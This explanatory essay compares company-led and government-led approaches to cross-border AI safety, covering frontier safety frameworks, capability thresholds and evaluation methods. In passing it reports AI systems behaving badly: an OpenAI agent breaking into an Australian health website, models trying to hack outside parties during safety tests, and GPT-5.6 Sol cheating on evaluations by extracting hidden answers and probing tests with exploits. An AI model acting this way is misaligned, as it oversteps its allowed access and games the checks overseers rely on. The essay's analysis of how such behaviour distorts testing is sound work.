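# Who should make AI safe across borders: companies acting on their own, or governments agreeing on what safety means

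## The two approaches and the dispute between them

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. People in nearly every country use those models, and attackers can use them against targets almost anywhere, so a safety failure in one country can cause harm in another. There are two competing approaches to this problem. The first is company-led action, in which firms design and carry out safety measures themselves, alone or jointly, without being legally required to. The second is government-led coordination, in which states agree on definitions, tests or rules, and then expect or require companies to follow them.

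An incident in 2026 sharpened the dispute. In July, Calif, a small security firm in Palo Alto, California, used AI to find a serious flaw in WeChat, the app that more than a billion people, most of them in China, use for messages and payments. Calif's engineers reported the flaw directly to Tencent, the app's Chinese owner. By the time Calif published *WeWorm* (2026) on 8 September, Tencent had blocked the attack for all users. No government agency appears in the paper's timeline of the repair. The incident raises the question of whether this kind of company-to-company repair is the model for AI safety or proves that something larger is missing.

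The next day, the news site Semafor gave one answer in the headline of an article by J.D. Capelouto (2026), *Why we can't rely on governments to handle AI safety*. Capelouto quoted Samm Sacks, a specialist in US-China technology policy, who said that "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders". Calif itself called any attempt to curb AI development because of such flaws "the wrong lesson", but it also asked the United States, China and other governments to work together and with private industry. In *AI armageddon looks different from China*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke took the repair as a sign that the two countries can share information about risks, and asked policymakers to demand far more openness from AI companies. Tencent says it has fixed the flaw, but according to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*, it published no advisory,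 and Calif would not say whether the underlying flaw is gone.

### What each side argues

The case for companies acting on their own rests mainly on expertise and speed. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) supports the argument about expertise with an example from the nuclear industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, US nuclear operators saw that one firm's failure could destroy public confidence in all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and experts from each firm began to inspect the others. The writer, who sits on the institute's advisory board and so is hardly neutral, credits it with nearly five decades of safer and more profitable operation. In the writer's view, it worked because the industry supplied the best experts and because the institute limited itself to learning about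 risks, leaving binding rules and penalties to others.

The argument about speed is that models change every few months and official standards do not. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay on US policy, warns that a safety standard issued by the Trump administration "tomorrow" might be irrelevant by September. Waiting for a standard also costs developers money, because it uses up part of the few months before competitors catch up, when developers recover much of the cost of training a model.

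The case for governments starts with the companies' financial interests. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, welcomes recent warnings from AI executives but argues that firms that profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks or decide how much risk a society should accept. Emma Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that a system does not count as a safety regime if it depends on which chief executive is in charge. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) interprets the record as showing that, over two years, each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, with no outside standard to prevent it.

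This case is easiest to see in disclosure. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian health department website. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, and later apologised for both the breach and the slow response. An August article in Fortune (2026) had already argued more generally that the public should not have to hope that companies will disclose their models' dangerous behaviour.

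Both sides build on the same fact, the concentration of AI talent in the private sector. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The Los Angeles Times contributor sees such a concentration of talent as a reason to let the industry review itself, while Hatheway sees it as the reason real enforcement is lacking.

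Each case also has a weak point. The contributor admits that firms in self-regulating industries behave well partly because they fear government will otherwise step in, and that the US government seems to have lost the ability to make that threat credible. If so, the nuclear example supports only industry review backed by government, not industry review alone. The weak point in the case for government rules is that a law may not apply when something goes wrong. California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill and later signed a narrower one. Brandon Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the narrower law did not cover an OpenAI hack in 2026.

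### Who acts, and what comes first

People in this dispute often confuse the question of who acts, a company or a state, with the question of what they settle first, a repair for the case at hand or a shared definition of what counts as safe. "Leave it to the companies" usually suggests a company making a repair, and "governments must agree first" suggests states writing a definition, but companies also write shared definitions and states also make repairs.

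| | Repair first | Shared definition first |
|---|---|---|
| **A company acts** | Calif finds a flaw in WeChat and tells Tencent (July 2026) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint body to set safety benchmarks (September 2026) |
| **A state acts** | The US government takes Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline (mid-2026) | Australia announces legal duties for all "frontier AI" companies operating there (November 2026) |

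The Fable 5 case shows that a state can act very fast on a single case, which counts against the view that governments are simply too slow. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* treats the shutdown as proof that Washington can switch off the most powerful models overnight, and Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, called it the first real global impact that a government had had on a model provider. But states struggle to say in advance which models they will act against and on what grounds. The Hyperdimensional essay criticizes this uncertainty, noting that developers had no date by which to expect a standard that would satisfy the administration.

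Companies can work on definitions without a state. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three firms in the table are pressing ahead "without government oversight". Australia's plan shows how little detail an official definition can have at the start. The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", but it has given no thresholds for deciding which companies or models that covers, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

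The WeChat repair is good evidence that two firms on opposite sides of a political divide can fix a known flaw without waiting for a treaty. But it worked in a field where everyone already agreed on what safety meant. Nobody at Calif or Tencent needed persuading that a stranger should not be able to take over someone's account with a phone call. People who agree about that may still disagree about whether a new model is too good at biology to release, so the repair provides little evidence about who should decide that question.

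Many proposals combine the two approaches. Kent Walker wrote in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026) that Google prefers an industry-backed standards organisation under federal oversight. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects both kinds of body and wants each company to be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Brookings, a Washington think tank, published advice that the G7 governments should accept the companies' offer of standards and make them enforceable.

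### The basic concepts

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A model that qualifies this year may not qualify next year, so any rule that names particular models will become outdated.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might record how far a model can break into a practice computer network, or give it a task with clear limits and watch whether it stays within them. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a developer might decide to withhold any model that can give a beginner real help towards a biological weapon until stronger protections are in place. A *safety framework* is the published policy that combines evaluations and thresholds, setting out which dangerous capabilities the developer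 tests for and what the developer does on finding them. Much of the dispute concerns outside checks because the developer writes the framework, usually runs most of the tests, and judges the results.

An *AI security institute* is a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which began as AI "safety" institutes. Neither works as a licensing office. CAISI operates through voluntary agreements with developers, as Hatheway notes. In the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK body states that it does not seek to mandate requirements, and hopes instead to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. (The same post names a US partner called the Center for Advancing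 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name.)

The remaining terms describe how firmly a rule binds a company. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that the company can later revise or drop, though doing so causes some embarrassment. A *technical standard* is an agreed written specification, such as how to run a test so that different laboratories get comparable results. It isn't binding on its own, but a law, a contract or an industry body can require companies to meet it. A *law* binds everyone within its scope and carries penalties, and as California found, the scope matters as much as the penalties. A *self-regulatory organisation* falls between a promise and a law. It allows an industry to set and enforce rules for its own members, sometimes under a public regulator. Most large developers already belong to an industry group, the Frontier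 Model Forum, but Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, points out that the Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

### A short chronology

- July 2023: Seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make voluntary commitments to the White House, among them to test models before release.
- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China joins the closing declaration, the US and UK announce their institutes, and seven developers agree to testing by the UK institute before release, as set out in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*.
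- May 2024: At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks.
- February 2025: At the Paris summit US Vice President JD Vance says he has come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, a remark quoted in Neuron Makers' *The Rules*. The US and UK decline to sign the closing statement.
- June 2026: President Trump orders a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators. The order, as the Hoover Institution notes, explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.
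- July 2026: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a US-backed standards body. China launches a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, a development discussed in Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026).
- August 2026: The European Commission gains the power to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, a year after those duties began to apply.
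- September 2026: Amodei calls on the industry to slow down and coordinate. Leading US companies sign a voluntary White House accord, which in the view of Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, leaves them free to define their own oversight.
- 10 November 2026: Australia announces its plan for binding duties and a regulator.
- 4 December 2026: The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, publishes principles for responsible development at a gathering of major AI companies, reported in the Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026).

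Most of these steps are voluntary, and the EU's powers are the main exception already in force. The list also centres on summits and leaves out China's domestic rules. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals, which were effectively licences. The process now resembles registration, and most of the testing it requires concerns political and social content.

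### The tasks

Whether companies or governments lead, protecting people across borders requires seven tasks. Later tasks tend to depend on earlier ones, though the WeChat repair shows that people can sometimes do a later task first.

1. Define: say what counts as safe, and for which models.
2. Test: check models against that definition, so that the same model gets the same answer from different testers.
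3. Warn and repair: tell the people whom a flaw or incident endangers, in whatever country they live, and fix it.
4. Agree among companies: get rivals to keep a common rule when each could gain by breaking it.
5. Agree among governments: get states with different interests and legal systems to accept a common rule, or at least one another's tests.
6. Enforce: give someone the access to discover a breach and the power to penalise it.
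7. Slow or stop: hold back development or release when a model reaches a limit.

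## Saying what counts as safe

Companies and governments usually define a safe AI model indirectly, by listing severe harms and describing the abilities a model would need to cause them. Their lists of harms overlap a good deal, but the levels of ability they set, and the duties attached to each level, overlap much less.

### How companies define it

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies that twelve developers have published and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. A model below every threshold therefore counts as safe enough by default. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all follow this pattern, but they set different thresholds and respond differently when a model crosses one.

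OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model is at High when it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, for example by giving a novice real help with a known biological weapon. OpenAI then needs safeguards before release. A model is at Critical when it opens up an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well, and until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough, it says it will "halt further development". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership approves or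 rejects, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and AI research. The April 2026 version added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches a misuse level, such as the one for cyberattack, Google must secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and show that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model outside the company. The requirement to reduce the remaining risk doesn't apply to internal use or further development. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with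 limited external accountability.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping an earlier pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has four thresholds:

- significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapon
- significant help with novel ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19
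- enough access and autonomy for an AI system to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely
- the ability to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it will do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it does not promise to follow the industry-wide list if other companies don't. It judges its own models and explains its reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company's management, has been able to request external review of those reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version log (2026).

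The table below compares the harms that the three companies cover with those in the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act.

| Harm | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two levels | One critical and one tracked level | Two thresholds | Named risk |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study, no level | Same levels as above | No threshold | Named risk |
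| Cyberattack | Two levels | One critical level | No threshold | Named risk |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | Not tracked | One "exploratory" level | No threshold | Named risk |
| Automated or much faster AI research | Two levels | Two critical levels | One threshold | Not a named risk |
| Models escaping or undermining human control | Under study, no level | One tracked level | One threshold (sabotage) | Named risk |

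Chemical and biological weapons are the one harm for which every company has a threshold and the Code also names a risk.

All three companies describe the dangers more definitely than the protections against them. When OpenAI published its current framework, it had not yet determined which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model. Google says it may not decide on specific protections until a model reaches a given level. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations or protections will be needed, so it asks developers for "a strong argument" that the risk is low.

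The companies are converging on the *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Google requires one when a model reaches a critical level, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases as a new part of the company's process. A safety case can take account of new evidence, but someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that "one actor's view of what constitutes good risk assessment" may differ greatly from another's.

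### How governments define it

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant effect on the European market, either because of a model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. This is much broader than OpenAI's "severe harm". A model falls under the definition if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

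The Code of Practice then narrows the definition to four named risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for others. But each company that signs the Code defines its own tiers of risk and says which are acceptable, so the companies' own definitions become part of legal compliance. OpenAI uses one vocabulary for itself and another for regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, refers to "systemic risk" and describes cyber offence as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". When it announced that document in May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

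Computing power is easy to count but a weak guide to danger. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want common safety standards to include limits on capability. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other evaluations. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models went past a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could also differ greatly in danger, for instance if a developer had trained only one of them to hack. Computing power and perplexity can help regulators choose which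 models to examine, but neither is enough to determine which models are safe.

Britain and the United States have changed what their testing institutes look for. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, directed it towards chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department asked its renamed institute, CAISI, to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors and covert influence in foreign AI systems. Neither remit sets a level of ability at which a model becomes unacceptable.

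California's 2025 act on frontier AI treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would meet that test but fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Anthropic deliberately uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document.

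In Chinese, the word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the old and new names of the British institute could have the same Chinese translation. Chinese officials also use the word more broadly. *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, notes that China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and expanded in 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, but also discrimination and disruption to employment. The framework is guidance, but the rules on registration and testing are binding. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) explains that these rules began as a way to stop AI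 from disrupting the state's controls on information.

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a shared scientific account. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and scientists from 30 countries, including China, contributed to the 2024 interim edition. Chatham House points out that this edition didn't promote a single definition of AI safety. Later editions use "systemic risks" for broad social effects such as disruption to labour markets. The EU Code uses the same phrase mainly for weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, so two officials could agree to "address systemic risk" while having different problems in mind.

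### One model under seven schemes

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good test of how far these definitions match. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level.

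A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general instruction. OpenAI cited several results:

- Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks.
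- OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a set of 20 newer ones in V8, a browser component. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model and found two zero-days along the way.
- In tests that human experts led, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

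This is strong evidence of ability, but the examples in the announcement come from browsers and an operating system. OpenAI itself judged that they amounted to "many" critical systems.

| Scheme | Equivalent level? | Evidence that would place Astra there | Duty that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, Critical | Zero-day attacks on many hardened systems, or novel attacks from a general instruction | Halt until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard; safeguards in development and at release |
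| Google | Partly: its only cyber level | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Astra probably qualifies, but *this cannot be determined* without Google's own assessment | Stronger security, a safety case and internal approval before outside release; no halt |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | None for hacking skill alone. Whether Astra would meet the sabotage threshold *cannot be determined*, because that depends on its access and use | None for hacking skill alone |
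| EU AI Act and Code | No graded equivalent | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission. Astra is very likely above the line, but its exact compute *cannot be determined* | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyber offence; report serious incidents; secure the model |
| UK AISI | No level in its remit | *Cannot be determined* | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
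| US CAISI | No level in its remit | *Cannot be determined* | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| China | No clear equivalent | *Cannot be determined* | Registration and testing, if a company offers the model to the public in China |

The same hacking ability puts a model at the top of OpenAI's scale and on the only step of Google's, but isn't covered by Anthropic's. A government therefore can't ask all three companies whether a model is "Critical" and expect comparable answers. Anthropic may still take precautions against hacking that its policy doesn't require.

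Under Google's definition, the company may also take into account what other public models can already do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker protections, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for one company deciding about one model, but if every company used it, it would let the least careful developer lower the safety standard for the rest.

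OpenAI's own duty was less clear than the word "halt" suggests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra's safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists substantial protections for internal use, including encryption of the model, monitoring of its reasoning, and an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it. But in the 27 days between "cannot rule out" and release, OpenAI decided both what a Critical model required and whether its own model met the requirement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

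### Three ways to reconcile the definitions

The most ambitious solution is one full definition, with the same harms, levels and duties everywhere. Chatham House argues that states "will never fully align on a single definition of AI safety", partly because their politics differ and partly because safety itself changes as the science develops. The companies' record supports the second reason, because it shows disagreements and revisions that differences between political systems can't explain. OpenAI credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria and Anthropic's for some of its reporting, yet these companies still disagree on whether hacking needs a threshold. Anthropic also reworded two of its thresholds within about three months of the February rewrite, one of them because readers could interpret a phrase about doubling the rate of AI progress in two ways.

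In *Dispatch from Bletchley Park*, Andrijanič and Lawler (2023) offered some evidence on the other side, reporting that EU and US officials had agreed on 65 definitions of AI terms. A common vocabulary is useful and probably necessary for further agreement. But agreeing on what a term means is much easier than agreeing on how much risk to accept, and Andrijanič and Lawler thought legal systems could not be fully harmonized.

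A short list of prohibitions, or "red lines", requires much less agreement. Its supporters can reply to Chatham House that states need to agree only on a few severe harms. The overlap between the companies' lists, the EU Code and the Chinese framework makes such agreement plausible, as does a March 2024 meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines on self-replication, power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Governments have managed one narrow prohibition of this kind. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

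The reply falls short because agreement on a few harms is enough to decide what to test for, but not whether a particular model, such as Astra, may be released. The Beijing scientists said that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm. Read literally, that rules out building a model with Astra's abilities, however good its safeguards, while OpenAI's framework allows the company to release such a model once the safeguards are good enough. Two governments could sincerely agree that AI-driven cyberattacks are unacceptable and still disagree about whether they had banned the ability or only the attack. They would also need to agree on what counts as severe. California's and OpenAI's thresholds for economic damage differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

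The remaining option is a table of equivalences. Each state or company would keep its own definition, and the table would record which levels are close enough for one party to accept another's assessment. With mutual recognition, a model that had passed in one country wouldn't need a full new assessment in the next. This option best fits the position of Chatham House, which recommends looking for "functional equivalence" between different ways of managing risk. OpenAI's mapping of its own practices onto European and Californian requirements is a partial precedent, although the company draws up that table and vouches for it itself.

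The Astra comparison suggests that a full table would have many gaps at first. A state can't recognise another state's cyber level if that state hasn't set one. Filling the gaps would mean negotiating a threshold for each of the few harms on the shared list, which is a smaller job than writing a complete definition of safety. Mutual recognition also needs evidence that each side trusts. Anthropic urges countries to harmonise their "standards of evidence" to avoid a race to the bottom, which is a real danger if developers can choose to be assessed in the country with the easiest assessment.

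Even this may be too much for the United States and China for now. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and they share testing methods and warnings of new threats. They would not have to accept each other's results or agree on definitions. He thinks it matters far more that each country gets better at building AI safely than that both do the same things, but he concedes that this may not be enough. For countries that already trust one another's institutions, a short list of harms combined with a table of equivalences seems most workable.

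### What a narrow definition leaves out

A short list of severe harms excludes many that people already face. OpenAI, for example, tracks a risk most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Discrimination in hiring would probably fail the "net new" test because employers discriminated long before AI. Job losses would probably fail the last test because they build up gradually and governments can respond. Harm to a child from a chatbot, however grave, falls far below the severity threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries.

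OpenAI handles child safety separately from its framework. Astra's system card includes tests for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to minors than to adults. A poor result on those tests would not make the model High or Critical, so it would not trigger the framework's duty to withhold release. In China, by contrast, Sheehan describes strict rules for companion chatbots as part of the same regulatory system that handles model registration.

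Objections to the narrow approach go back to the first summit, at Bletchley. Before it began, more than 100 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that it shut out the workers and communities AI was already affecting. Andrijanič and Lawler wanted later summits to cover the "full spectrum" of harms, including disinformation and algorithmic bias. They also noted that countries in the Global South tended to see AI more as an economic opportunity, which makes a definition built around rare catastrophes harder for them to accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected to the British institute dropping bias from its work when it changed its name.

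A broader definition is difficult to agree on because it brings in the questions that most divide states. Chinese regulators count politically unwelcome content as a safety problem, while the Trump administration has alleged that earlier American safety policy was a cover for censorship. Discrimination and labour law also vary widely between democracies. There is a good case for keeping those subjects out of a cross-border definition and leaving them to national law, but only where a country has such law and enforces it. Elsewhere, a model can pass every frontier test and go on sale without anyone being responsible for checking how it affects job applicants or children.

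## Testing so that the same model gets the same answer

Suppose two governments agree that no company may release a model above a certain level of hacking ability. Each still has to find out how able a given model is. If their testers work differently, one government may approve a model that the other bans, even though both are following the agreement. The governments therefore also need to measure ability the same way. Testers have to settle at least six things: the tasks, the software around the model, whether its safeguards are on, how many attempts it gets, how to score them, and what score counts as a pass.

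### The choices in a test

Tasks stop being useful for comparison once every strong model can do them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations". Transformer's *Going in blind* took this as a sign that abilities were advancing faster than tests for danger. Tasks also lose value if a model has seen them in training, as OpenAI feared with some of Astra's results, so public testers increasingly keep their questions secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, which the data company Scale AI developed with the US institute. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that the institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also launched a platform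 that grades models on exclusive data. Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but two countries with separate secret questions can't tell whether they are measuring the same thing.

The software around a model, called a harness or scaffold, lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. A harness that suits one model can limit another's performance. The model itself can also vary between hosting companies, which sometimes run compressed versions or limit how much text it can take in at once. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, warns that such versions can differ materially in ability.

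A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get from a model, while a test with safeguards off shows what the model could do if someone got past the protections or stole it. Both are reasonable to measure, but the results aren't interchangeable. Misunderstandings about the set-up can also be dangerous. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that models had tried to hack outside parties during safety tests. A source told Axios that some tests allowed internet access for realism, but that the companies involved hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side expected the tests to run differently.

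The number of attempts can greatly change a test result. If a model has a one-in-five chance of completing an attack, and each attempt is independent, it has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Two testers could therefore report 20 percent and 89 percent for the same model if one averages the attempts and the other counts any success. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one to a customer who needs the model to work every time.

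Scoring is simple when a task has one right answer. Otherwise, testers often use another AI model as the grader, and its mistakes affect the scores. Testers also need a rule for scoring models that cheat.

Finally, someone has to set the pass mark and decide what happens near it. Anthropic had set scores in advance for ruling out its next level of risk from automated AI research, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Transformer reports that the company then surveyed 16 employees, who judged that the model probably wasn't capable enough to pose that risk. They may well have been right, since they worked with the model every day, but a regulator in another country could not repeat that test.

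### Two models on both sides of the line

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, in June 2026. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass.

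METR normally counts an attempt in which the model cheats as a failure. It also calculated the results with those attempts left out and with them counted as successes. A law could ban the release of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 50-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lawful |
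| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unlawful, but the interval includes the limit |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Unlawful |

The model and its recorded behaviour are identical in every row, so whether OpenAI may release it depends only on the scoring rule. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what a set of tasks lasting up to a day can measure. METR relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

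METR's usual rule makes sense for research, but it would work badly in a law of this kind, because a model that cheats more gets a lower score and is therefore more likely to be legal. Counting cheating as success could overstate a model's ability, since finding a leaked answer doesn't show that it can do weeks of engineering. The best rule probably depends on the harm. Breaking into the test's software is some evidence of hacking ability, so a limit on hacking might reasonably count it, but a limit on automated research should not.

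The choice would also affect some developers much more than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploited gaps in a test across 25 scenarios, and found rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The software used to run a model during a test, called a harness, can affect the result as much as the scoring method can. On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzle games, published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9 percent with the "Provider Adapter" harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long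 conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

The two headline runs also used different amounts of reasoning, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the adapter. Across all six reasoning settings in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard scores run from 17.5 to 62.7 percent and the adapter scores from 96.7 to 99.9. If a law set a limit of 80 percent on this benchmark, Astra would be lawful at every setting with one harness and unlawful at every setting with the other. (The games measure how well a model learns rather than how dangerous it is, so nobody should write such a law. The same problem would arise with a test of hacking.)

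ARC Prize reports both results because the standard harness compares developers' models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its own developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison that mixed the two kinds of result spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. It set Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness.

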